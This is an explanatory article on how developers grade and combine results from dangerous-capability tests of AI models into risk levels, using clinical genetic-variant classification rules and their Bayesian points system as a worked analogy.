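# Grading and combining evidence from dangerous-capability tests of AI models

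## From test results to a risk level

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. AI developers run them on new models, usually before release, and outside evaluators run some as well. Many developers have published capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reports that most set such thresholds and use test results to check whether a model has crossed one.

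That check is hard because the results can all be on different scales. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model beat the novice score on a virology quiz. It gave a team of experts who tried to misuse it some good advice, but it also made serious mistakes. When the model worked alone with software tools, it finished part of a long design task. In a small trial, novices who had the model did a little better than novices who had only the internet, though the gap could be luck. These results, with any other evidence on the same threshold, make up the model's dossier, and the developer has to get one answer from it.

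There is no agreed way to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and human trials into something a decision-maker can use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved problems.

### What each kind of test leaves out

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers use these tests. It is the industry's account of its own practice, but it discusses the weak points fairly openly.

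The quiz is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that is usually graded automatically. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, and they make it easy to compare models. But a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of real harm, because it leaves out factors such as access to materials and laboratories. Developers also often don't check whether the questions measure the intended skill.

In a red-team exercise, experts play the attacker. They question the model over many turns, change their approach when it fails, and can find dangerous help that a fixed list of questions would miss. The result depends a lot on who the experts are and how long they have. Without a comparison group, the exercise also doesn't show how much the same people could have done with a search engine.

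In agent tasks, the model uses tools to carry out a multi-step job on its own. A common example in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises cover only limited parts of a real attack. Results also depend on the tools available, so a model that fails a test today may pass it with tools released next year.

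The human trial is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't on the same task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) doesn't count such studies as capability evaluations, because they measure the effect of the model's help on people and not the model's own performance. A developer asking whether a novice could build a weapon wants to know that effect. A trial can exaggerate the danger, because the organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. It can also miss a real effect, because the organisers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps and rarely have many participants.

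All four kinds of test depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on a weapons quiz even if it could answer them correctly, so some developers keep a version with fewer safety restrictions just for testing.

Developers tend to start with the tests that take the least effort, and the Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence of three. A relative capability assessment compares the new model, mostly on benchmarks, with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, and takes days. If the new model is clearly stronger, a bottleneck assessment tests the particular skills that experts believe stand between an attacker and success, such as practical laboratory technique. If no bottleneck seems to remain, a threat simulation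 runs people or the model through a large part of an attack scenario, using safe substitutes. In practice the steps overlap, and the bottleneck assessment in particular depends on experts having picked the right bottlenecks. For example, if they test only whether a model can invent a new pathogen, they may miss that it can greatly help an attacker with an existing one.

Sometimes good tests give results that seem to conflict. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank of that name, cites two from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, the researchers found no significant effect on completing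 a multi-stage task. (An odds ratio of 4.7 is less dramatic than it looks. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, it would mean about 54 per cent of the other group.)

Both results can be right, because writing a protocol is different from carrying it out, and a trial of that size can find no significant effect even when there is one. According to Musheno, a capability matters according to how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harm. A trained virologist with a laboratory may need only the protocol, while a novice needs much more. Two graders could therefore read these studies in opposite ways just because they have different attackers in mind, and this is more likely when a threshold doesn't specify the attacker.

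### Why failure and success count differently

Some test results are much stronger evidence than others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Ruling a capability out means having high confidence that it is absent, and ruling it in means having high confidence that it is present at a worrying level. The standard also asks developers to say whether they set these thresholds before or after running the test.

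The worked example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices (science undergraduates) score 60 per cent. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone at a real bench, so a model that scores below 60 per cent almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. Such a score is strong evidence against the capability. A score above 60 per cent is only minor evidence for it, and more testing is needed.

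The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the biology tests behind one of Anthropic's model reports. They include virology questions with images, a test of evading DNA suppliers' order screening, and short computational biology tasks. The reported methods include rule-in and rule-out thresholds, with human and model baselines.

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI who also worked on STREAM, has argued that a model that fails nearly any dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but that nobody can yet say a model is dangerous because it passes. His argument follows a sceptic's responses to a series of tests. Suppose a model does well on hard biology questions whose answers are not easy to look up. The sceptic replies that knowing facts is not the same as making experiments work. Experts then write a test on fixing failed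 experiments, and a later model passes it. The sceptic then objects that a novice might not know what to ask, or might be too clumsy for laboratory work. When a laboratory trial shows that the model does help novices, the sceptic answers that terrorists don't have a proper laboratory, and would still have to get materials and plan an attack.

Each of these replies has some merit, but each also raises the standard of evidence. Righetti worries that models could match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still find the evidence too thin to justify expensive safeguards. That worry looks better founded now than when he raised it in 2024. Musheno notes that by 2025 the UK AI Security Institute was reporting frontier models above expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests. An easy quiz therefore no longer rules out much for a leading model.

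A made-up example shows where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose 95 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of harmless ones would pass a certain easy quiz. A dangerous model is then about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a harmless one (0.95 / 0.60), so a pass should move a grader who thought the model 50 per cent likely to be dangerous to only about 61 per cent. A harmless model is 8 times as likely to fail as a dangerous one (0.40 / 0.05), so a failure should move the same grader down to about 11 per cent.

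The strength of the rule-out depends on the figure of 5 dangerous models in 100 that fail. If elicitation is poor and 30 in 100 fail, the ratio drops from 8 to about 1.3, and the grader puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 43 per cent, having learned almost nothing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers' safety plans assume, without stating it, that a model is unlikely to have the dangerous capability if evaluators can't get it to do well on the substitute tasks. That may well be true in a given case, but it still needs an argument, because poor testing can produce the same low score as a weak model.

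To get a real rule-in result, Righetti suggests a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, about three months and something like a garage laboratory, and has to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the techniques without other help. He admits that people would still argue about who counts as a non-expert and whether a success rate of 5 per cent is alarming enough or it would have to be 50 per cent. If both groups did well, the trial would show no uplift from the model, but the result would still be very bad news about biological weapons.

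### Grading, combining and deciding

Getting from a dossier to a decision involves three jobs, and developers often run them together.

One job is to grade the strength of evidence of each result by itself, meaning how far the result should shift a grader's view and in which direction. Graders in several fields use steps such as supporting, moderate, strong and very strong. The strength depends on factors such as the number of questions, the quality of the elicitation, the human baseline and how closely the task resembles the feared harm. Calibration, where possible, means setting these strengths by checking them against cases whose true answer is known.

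People can also combine the graded results into a risk level, the category the developer assigns to the model, such as OpenAI's High or Critical. A combination rule is a rule, fixed in advance, for doing this.

Then someone has to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. That decision depends on the risk level, but also on costs, the available safeguards and how much risk is acceptable, which no test can measure.

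Older industries make a similar division. Ziosi and colleagues follow the international standards for risk management, which put risk analysis (working out how large a risk is) before risk evaluation (comparing it with criteria set beforehand) and mitigation (reducing it). Grading and combining evidence belong to analysis. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers separate the people who run the assessments from those who make the final decision, so that project pressure doesn't fall directly on the technical staff. But it says it gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need more safeguards, which is what developers have to decide when they convert the dossier into a risk level.

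Separating the assessment of evidence from the choice of risk level matters most when the evidence is unclear. A developer may assign the higher level because its tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, even though they haven't shown it either. This precautionary classification can be sensible, but it is easy to misread as a statement about the evidence. An outsider who sees only the level can't tell whether the developer found the capability or merely failed to rule it out, and a less cautious developer with the same results will publish a different level.

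The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that testers failed to draw out a model's full ability. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave no such margin. Developers who do leave one need to know whether the graders have already allowed for underestimated ability, or they may count the same uncertainty twice.

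### The main families of combination rule

Most ways of combining results belong to one of six families, or mix several of them.

- Any single trigger: the model gets the higher level as soon as one result reaches a set mark.
- All conditions required: the model gets the higher level only if every result on a list reaches its mark.
- Lookup table: a table fixed in advance gives the level for each combination of graded results, as in the scheme that clinical geneticists use for gene variants.
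- Added points: each result earns points for or against according to its strength, and the total decides the level.
- Bayesian updating: the grader starts with a probability that the capability is present, and multiplies the odds by a ratio for each result, as in the quiz example above.
- Overall expert judgement: people read the whole dossier and choose a level without any fixed arithmetic.

An all-conditions rule for safety is also a single-trigger rule for concern. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for developers whose systems are well behind the leaders, treats a model as safe "if all of the following hold", so failing any one condition is enough to lose that status. A developer's statement that it requires every condition is therefore unclear unless it also specifies whether the conditions are for judging a model safe or for raising concern.

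*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, describes a method in which each threat has several possible routes, and each route requires its own set of capabilities. A model poses the risk if it has all the capabilities for at least one route. For example, if the threat is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant alone, but it becomes much more serious in a model that can also exploit software flaws and move from one machine to another.

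As tests are added, a single-trigger rule flags more harmless models, while a rule that needs every test to be positive misses more dangerous ones. If ten independent tests each give a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless models, the single-trigger rule will flag about 40 per cent of harmless models. If each test also catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, the rule that needs all ten will catch only about 35 per cent of them. Real tests are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme, but both kinds of error would still increase.

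Dependence between tests distorts points scoring and Bayesian updating more. Two virology quizzes that draw on the same textbook knowledge are hardly two separate pieces of evidence, so a grader who adds both scores, or multiplies both likelihood ratios, will be too confident. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Expert judgement can allow for such overlap, and for oddities that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. But experts can't easily show an outsider why other experts would have given the same dossier the same level, or why they would have done so themselves with a launch date a week away.

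### Measuring whether graders agree

Whether different people reach the same level is something researchers can measure. The obvious measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of cases where two graders match, but this is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, because graders who say "no" nearly all the time will match nearly all the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

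kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two graders each rate 100 models and flag 10 as dangerous. Both flag the same 5 models, each flags 5 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 85, so they agree on 90 models out of 100. If each had flagged 10 models at random, both would flag a given model with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and neither would flag it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If the graders had flagged no models in common, they would still have agreed on 80 out of 100, and kappa would have been slightly below zero.

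*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a medical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 traces of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the AI graders. Yet the obstetricians' kappa is higher, at 0.69, because abnormal readings are common in their sample, so chance alone would produce much less agreement.

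The value of kappa depends on how chance agreement is calculated. Cohen's version, used here, calculates it from how often each grader says yes, and gives 0.44. Another version assumes that each grader tosses a fair coin, and gives 0.80 for the same 100 models. The usual verbal labels are not much help. The common scale labels 0.44 "moderate", but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement in reading shoulder fractures, acknowledges that the scale's boundaries are arbitrary.

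For rare and serious findings, Vanbelle and colleagues suggest looking at the positive cases separately. The two AI graders flagged 15 models between them, and both flagged 5 of those. A developer whose model is among the 15 would learn very little from the graders' overall agreement rate of 90 per cent.

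## Genetic variants: fixed rules for combining unlike evidence

Since 2015, clinical geneticists have had a published rule for combining evidence about a variant. Researchers have since translated it into probabilities, found inconsistencies in it, and tested whether laboratories using it reach the same answers.

A variant is a place where one person's DNA differs from the usual sequence. Most variants are harmless, but a few cause disease by damaging a gene. When a laboratory sequences a sick child's genes and finds a variant that nobody has studied closely, it must use very different kinds of evidence to judge whether the variant causes disease. The laboratory may know how common the variant is in the general population, whether sick relatives also carry it, how it affects a protein in a laboratory dish, and what effect software predicts it will have.

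*Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) sets out rules for combining different kinds of evidence about whether a genetic variant causes disease. It was written on behalf of two American professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). The rules cover Mendelian disorders, such as cystic fibrosis, which a fault in a single gene can cause. A mistake can hurt people other than the patient. If a laboratory wrongly reports that a variant causes a family's disease, doctors may stop monitoring relatives who don't carry it but are still at risk.

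The weights in the 2015 rules came from expert opinion. The working group asked laboratories for their existing protocols, and eleven sent them. The group used these to draw up criteria and rules for combining them, and its members tried the scheme for several weeks on variants that they or others had already classified. Participants at a workshop of more than 50 people also voted on how much each criterion should count.

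### The 28 criteria

There are 16 criteria for classifying a variant as pathogenic (disease-causing) and 12 for classifying it as benign. Each criterion has a default strength.

| Direction and strength | Number of criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic, very strong | 1 | The variant should destroy the gene's product, in a gene where such a loss is known to cause disease |
| Pathogenic, strong | 4 | The variant is new in the patient, neither parent has it, and tests confirm that they are the biological parents |
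| Pathogenic, moderate | 6 | The variant is absent from databases of the general population |
| Pathogenic, supporting | 5 | Several kinds of computer prediction point to damage |
| Benign, stand-alone | 1 | The variant's frequency in the general population is above 5 per cent |
| Benign, strong | 4 | A healthy adult has the variant, although the disease should have appeared early in life |
| Benign, supporting | 7 | Several kinds of computer prediction point to no effect |

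The strength of a piece of evidence depends on both the kind of fact and how well the laboratory has established it. For example, a variant that a child has but neither parent carries counts as strong evidence if tests have confirmed who the parents are, but only as moderate evidence if the laboratory has assumed this. A comparison of patients with healthy people counts as strong evidence if the odds ratio is above 5 and its confidence interval excludes 1. Very rare variants have too few carriers to meet that standard, so a laboratory may count it as moderate evidence if several unrelated patients with the same symptoms carry the variant and no healthy people do.

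The same finding can also be stronger evidence in one gene than in another. Suppose a variant puts a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so that the cell makes no working protein from that copy. In CFTR, the cystic fibrosis gene, that is very strong evidence that the variant is pathogenic. In MYH7, a gene linked to an inherited heart-muscle disease, it wouldn't be enough to call the variant pathogenic, because altered versions of the protein cause the disease and losing one copy isn't known to.

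Under the guidelines, the strength of evidence from a laboratory experiment depends on how closely the test resembles the body. Measuring an enzyme in the patient's own tissue gives better evidence than measuring one made in a dish, and testing the protein's whole function is better than testing one part of it. An AI evaluator has to judge in much the same way how closely a troubleshooting quiz resembles work at a laboratory bench.

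Richards and colleagues also address overlapping evidence. A laboratory that runs five prediction programs may count their agreement only once, because such programs often use the same or very similar inputs, such as how little a stretch of protein has changed during evolution. Richards and colleagues report that most of these programs were 65 to 80 per cent accurate on known disease variants and tended to predict damage where there was none.

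Laboratories may raise or lower the default strength when the evidence is unusually good or poor. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the rules less fixed than they look.

### From criteria to classes

Once a laboratory has decided which criteria a variant meets, it looks up the combination in a table. Any one of the combinations in a row is enough, and the numbers are minimums.

| Class | Sufficient combinations |
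|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 1 very strong with any of: 1 strong; 2 moderate; 1 moderate and 1 supporting; 2 supporting |
| | 2 strong |
| | 1 strong with any of: 3 moderate; 2 moderate and 2 supporting; 1 moderate and 4 supporting |
| Likely pathogenic | 1 very strong and 1 moderate |
| | 1 strong with either: 1 or 2 moderate; 2 supporting |
| | 3 moderate; 2 moderate and 2 supporting; 1 moderate and 4 supporting |
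| Likely benign | 1 strong benign and 1 supporting benign; 2 supporting benign |
| Benign | 1 stand-alone benign; 2 strong benign |
| Uncertain significance | Any other combination, or contradictory evidence |

In a made-up case, a child has a severe disorder and a variant that neither parent has, and tests confirm that they are the biological parents (strong). The variant is absent from population databases (moderate), and computer predictions suggest that it is damaging (supporting). One strong item and one moderate item are enough for "likely pathogenic". If the laboratory had only assumed parentage, it would have two moderate items and one supporting item. That combination isn't in the table, so the variant would be of uncertain significance.

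"Likely" here means more than 90 per cent certain. Richards and colleagues call this definition arbitrary, and chose it partly because laboratories had been using the word very differently. A cancer research agency's guideline had used 95 per cent, but the working group thought that doctors and patients would accept slightly more error. According to *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, the group also considered 90 per cent enough for a doctor to act on, and high enough that laboratories wouldn't often have to downgrade a variant later. The class boundaries therefore depend partly on a judgement about how much error is acceptable.

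A class for uncertainty means that a laboratory doesn't have to call a variant pathogenic or benign when the evidence is weak. Doctors can still be cautious with an uncertain variant without anyone labeling it pathogenic, whereas a precautionary classification of an AI model gives the model a higher-risk label to justify the caution. The working group expected its rules to put more variants in this class, and accepted that in exchange for fewer unsupported claims that a variant causes disease. However, a variant that nobody has studied gets the same label as one with good evidence both for and against its causing disease.

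The guidelines also separate a variant's classification from a patient's diagnosis. A laboratory should use all the cases studied to reach a single conclusion about the variant, and then ask separately what made each patient ill. It shouldn't call a variant pathogenic in one patient and harmless in another just because the variant doesn't explain the second patient's illness.

### The probabilities behind the table

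The working group had considered giving each criterion a number of points, which most of the people it consulted preferred. It decided against points because they would imply a numerical understanding of the evidence that didn't exist. The table nevertheless turned out to contain something very close to a points system.

Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker (2020), in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, build on their earlier finding that the guidelines are compatible with Bayesian updating. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

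odds = probability / (1 − probability)

final odds = starting odds × ratio for item 1 × ratio for item 2 × ...

The starting probability is 0.10, so the starting odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9. One very strong item multiplies the odds by 350. The other ratios are roots of that number:

- strong: 350 to the power 1/2, or about 18.7
- moderate: 350 to the power 1/4, or about 4.33
- supporting: 350 to the power 1/8, or about 2.08

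For benign evidence, the grader divides by the ratio.

The roots follow from equivalences implicit in the table. One strong item reaches "pathogenic" when combined with three moderate items, two moderate and two supporting, or one moderate and four supporting, so two supporting items equal one moderate item. Three moderate items reach "likely pathogenic", and so do one strong and one moderate, so one strong item equals two moderate ones. If two items of one strength equal one item of the next, and ratios multiply, each ratio must be the square root of the one above it.

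The number 350 can also be derived from the table. The weakest combinations that count as "likely pathogenic", such as three moderate items, have to raise the probability from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Three moderate items multiply the odds by the very strong ratio to the power 3/4, so that ratio must be about 350.

With these ratios, anyone can check whether the table treats equal evidence equally. Two combinations fail.

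Two strong items multiply the odds by 18.7 × 18.7, or about 350. The final odds are 350 / 9, or about 38.9, and the probability is 38.9 / 39.9, or about 0.975. Under the 2015 table, the variant is "pathogenic".

One very strong item and one moderate item multiply the odds by 350 × 4.33, or about 1,514. The final odds are about 168, which is a probability of about 0.994. Under the 2015 table, this variant is only "likely pathogenic".

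So the variant with the more confident label is about four times as likely to be harmless (2.5 per cent compared with 0.6 per cent). A laboratory that wants "pathogenic" to mean more than 99 per cent certain has to swap the two variants' classes.

The old table contradicts itself, whether or not one accepts the figure of 350. It treats two supporting items as equal to one moderate item, yet one very strong item reaches "pathogenic" when combined with two supporting items but not with one moderate item. Someone could argue that two independent strong findings are more trustworthy than one very strong finding, which might rest on a misunderstanding of the gene, but that would not explain this inconsistency.

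British laboratories have corrected both combinations. *Re‐evaluation of missense variant classifications in NF2* compares the 2015 table with the 2020 version from the Association for Clinical Genomic Science, the UK's professional body for the field. In the British version, one very strong and one moderate item are enough for "pathogenic", but two strong items must be accompanied by at least one moderate or two supporting items.

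### The points version

Multiplying likelihood ratios is awkward at a laboratory bench, and points remove the need for it. Every ratio in the system is 350 raised to some number of eighths, so a supporting item is one eighth, a moderate item two, a strong item four and a very strong item eight. Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents. A grader can therefore count eighths:

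points = 8 × log(ratio) / log(350)

This gives 8, 4, 2 and 1 points for the four strengths, and the same numbers as negatives for benign evidence. Teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026) give the class boundaries below. The probabilities follow from the formula and a starting probability of 10 per cent.

| Points | Class | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | 99.4 per cent or more |
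| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90 to 98.8 per cent |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 10 to 81 per cent |
| −1 to −5 | Likely benign | 0.3 to 5 per cent |
| −6 or less | Benign | 0.14 per cent or less |

(Six points strictly give 89.99 per cent, which the scale rounds up. A laboratory that wanted "benign" to mean a probability below 0.1 per cent would have to put that boundary at −7.)

The child in the made-up case has 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, or about 95 per cent. Without confirmation of the parents' identity, the total drops to 5, or about 81 per cent. Each total gives the same class as the table, but the score also shows how close the 5-point result is to the boundary.

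Points make some further oddities in the 2015 table easy to see, because the table has gaps where nobody listed a combination.

| Evidence | Points | Probability | Class in the 2015 table | Class by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 very strong | 8 | 97.5% | Uncertain significance | Likely pathogenic |
| 1 strong, 2 moderate | 8 | 97.5% | Likely pathogenic | Likely pathogenic |
| 2 strong | 8 | 97.5% | Pathogenic | Likely pathogenic |
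| 1 very strong, 1 supporting | 9 | 98.8% | Uncertain significance | Likely pathogenic |
| 1 very strong, 1 moderate | 10 | 99.4% | Likely pathogenic | Pathogenic |
| 1 very strong, 2 supporting | 10 | 99.4% | Pathogenic | Pathogenic |

Read literally, the table puts combinations of evidence that are each worth eight points into three different classes. A sensible laboratory director would probably have overruled some of these results, but the classification would then have depended on who the director was.

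A variant with conflicting evidence can also change class. Suppose a variant has two strong items and one moderate item of evidence that it causes disease, and one supporting-level item against. Its score is 10 − 1 = 9, which makes it likely pathogenic. Under the 2015 rules, contradictory evidence makes the variant one of "uncertain significance", unless the laboratory decides that such a weak item doesn't really contradict the rest. Subtracting points removes the need for that decision, but anyone who sees only the total can't tell that the evidence conflicted.

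The points system requires less evidence than the table to classify a variant as "likely benign". A single supporting item, worth −1 point, is enough, whereas the table requires at least two. This difference comes from the starting probability. If only 10 per cent of variants are pathogenic, a variant with no evidence is already 90 per cent likely to be harmless, and one weak item raises that to about 95 per cent.

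Tavtigian and colleagues list this fixed starting probability as a weakness of the points system. It may suit a variant found in a sick patient, in a gene that fits the illness. It is much too high for most variants found by chance in healthy people, and Richards and colleagues had already urged extra caution with those. If the right starting probability is 1 per cent, six points give a probability of only about 45 per cent, and ten points about 94 per cent. The scale would still label the first variant "likely pathogenic" and the second "pathogenic". A points scale for AI tests would have the same problem, with less agreement about the right starting probability.

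Adding points also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given whether the variant is pathogenic. *OtoVCE*, which describes software for classifying hearing-loss variants, states this assumption and defends it on the grounds that population data, laboratory experiments and patient cases are largely separate kinds of evidence, and that the guidelines cap the total from computer predictions. That is reasonable for those categories, but the total would not show whether a laboratory had counted the same patients twice. Richards and colleagues point out that this can easily happen, because the same patients and relatives often appear in several published papers.

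### Setting strengths from known variants

Because the strengths are linked to likelihood ratios, researchers can measure them. They run a test on variants whose effects are already known and compare how often it flags the pathogenic ones with how often it flags the benign ones.

Suppose a laboratory tries a new experiment on 100 variants known to be pathogenic and 100 known to be benign. The experiment flags 90 of the pathogenic variants and 10 of the benign ones. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, which is within the range for moderate evidence of pathogenicity (4.33 to 18.7).

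The probability that a flagged variant is pathogenic depends on how likely it was to be pathogenic before the experiment. In this test, 90 of the 100 flagged variants were pathogenic, but that 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to every variant, because half of the variants tested were pathogenic to begin with. The flag multiplied the odds by nine. For a new variant with a starting probability of 10 per cent, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to even, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

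To show that an experiment provides strong evidence, a laboratory needs to test it on many variants already known to be pathogenic or benign. An experiment that catches 90 per cent of pathogenic variants counts as strong evidence only if it flags at most about 5 per cent of benign ones. Even if it flagged none, the laboratory would need to test about 60 benign variants to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 5 per cent. A perfect result on only ten would be much weaker evidence.

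The rule for computer predictions shows why measurement was needed. Under the 2015 guidelines, these predictions count only as supporting evidence, and only if they all agree. Ghosh, Oak and Plon (2017), in *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation*, point out that the guidelines don't specify how many programs a laboratory should use, or which ones. A laboratory's three programs might therefore agree on a variant when another laboratory's ten do not. Ghosh and colleagues compared 25 programs on 14,819 variants from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories deposit their classifications, and found that agreement varied widely with the choice of programs.

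Pejaver and colleagues, in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* (2022), set score ranges for individual programs to replace the requirement that programs agree. They studied 13 programs that predict the effect of missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another. For each program, they estimated the probability that a variant with a score near a given value was pathogenic, then used these estimates to assign strengths of evidence to ranges of scores. Most of the programs could provide supporting evidence, and several provided strong evidence at their most extreme scores. In 2025 Bergquist and colleagues applied the same method to three newer programs, AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY. All three could provide strong evidence that a variant was pathogenic and moderate evidence that it was benign, though sometimes for only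 a few variants.

A laboratory can now run one calibrated prediction program, and a very high score may earn four points where the 2015 rules would have allowed one. The experts who set the original weights put all agreeing predictions in one category, but the size of the score turned out to matter a great deal.

This kind of calibration depends on trustworthy labels. Laboratories may have used prediction programs when they classified the variants in ClinVar, so a study that tests the programs on those variants may partly be checking them against their own predictions. Developers may also have trained a program on the same variants. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing test variants carefully. Geneticists have thousands to choose from, but AI evaluators have no comparable collection of models known to be dangerous.

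### Nine laboratories and the same variants

This arithmetic doesn't show whether two laboratories will give a variant the same points. Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories*, tested the original table soon after its publication. They chose 99 variants covering all five classes. All nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. Those 90 were assigned at random, according to *Taming the genome*, a commentary on the study. Every laboratory classified its variants twice, once with its own system and once with the ACMG/AMP rules.

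Each laboratory's own system and the ACMG/AMP system gave the same class in 275 of 347 comparisons (79 per cent). In 48 of the 72 cases where they differed, the ACMG/AMP class was closer to "uncertain significance", mostly because laboratories classed variants as benign or likely benign more readily under their own systems.

Agreement between laboratories was much worse. The laboratories that classified a variant all gave it the same class only 34 per cent of the time. The new ACMG/AMP rules didn't improve agreement. Amendola and colleagues calculated a version of alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with more than two graders. It was 0.77 for the laboratories' own systems and 0.70 for the ACMG/AMP rules, and they report no statistically significant difference in agreement.

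Full agreement is a demanding measure. If three laboratories each independently had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the most common class, all three would choose it only about 34 per cent of the time. Some disagreements also matter less than others. A difference between "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" will often change nothing for the patient, while one between "likely pathogenic" and "uncertain significance" might change the treatment.

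After the laboratories discussed their disagreements by email and telephone, agreement rose to 70 of the 99 variants, or 71 per cent. This suggests that many of the original differences had causes that people could identify and fix, though it doesn't prove that the agreed classes were correct, since graders can talk each other into a mistake.

The clarifications from those discussions indicate the causes. Some address criteria that were plainly misapplied. One criterion covers variants that cause the same protein change as a known pathogenic variant, and Amendola and colleagues had to spell out that the variant under assessment can't serve as its own precedent. They also warned against giving very strong weight to a stop signal near the end of a gene, where the cell may still make a protein.

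Other clarifications concern missing data. Absence from a population database is moderate evidence that a variant is pathogenic, but only if the database would have recorded the variant in anyone sampled who carried it. Some sequencing methods miss longer insertions and deletions, and some regions have poor coverage. A laboratory that ignores these gaps may count a variant as absent when the sequencing could not have detected it. An evaluator who trusts a low score from a badly prompted model makes a similar mistake. Apparently healthy carriers can make a variant look more benign than it is, because the people who built the database may never have checked them for the disease.

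Vague wording also caused trouble. One criterion for classifying a variant as benign applies to genes in which shortened proteins "primarily" cause disease, and the study suggested defining "primarily" as more than 90 per cent. Another criterion lets a laboratory count a reputable source's conclusion when the laboratory can't see the underlying evidence. A laboratory that can see the evidence should grade it directly instead, to avoid counting it twice.

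All the clarifications on this list are about when a criterion applies or how strong it should be, and none is about the combination table. Correcting the table's two misplaced combinations would therefore have done little to improve agreement, because the laboratories had usually disagreed about the criteria before they used the table. Amendola and colleagues concluded that sharing data and discussing the rules could resolve most differences, but that professional judgement would prevent complete consensus.

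Laboratories have also adapted the 2015 rules to their own needs, so two laboratories can truthfully say they follow the rules and still apply different criteria. In a survey described in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, 97 per cent of laboratories reported using approaches consistent with the guidelines, but only 36 per cent used the criteria exactly as written.

Amendola, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) later found better agreement in *Variant Classification Concordance using the ACMG-AMP Variant Interpretation Guidelines*, a study of 158 variants. The laboratories agreed on 54 per cent of them at first and 84 per cent after review. Clearer guidance may have helped, but the 2016 set contained an unusually large share of difficult variants, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

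### Version 4

The professional bodies are now replacing the lookup table with points. In its 2026 slides, Mayo already encourages laboratories to classify variants by points and says the system is due to become official by 2026. The new version, usually called version 4, also reorganises the criteria.

ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, from the consortium that helps develop the standards, shows how the new scoring is meant to work. Evidence is arranged in a hierarchy, with broad categories such as observations in people and functional or predictive data. At each level, a grader adds the scores, applies a maximum and rounds down any fraction. In the worked example, a variant in a gene linked to hearing loss earns 2.5 points from affected people with one copy of the variant and 3 points from new variants in affected children. The total of 5.5 is reduced to 5, the maximum for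 that group. The variant's final score is 16, well within the "pathogenic" range.

The maximums are a rough solution to overlapping evidence. They keep many similar observations from deciding the class on their own, but they remove the same number of points whether the observations overlap or are fully independent.

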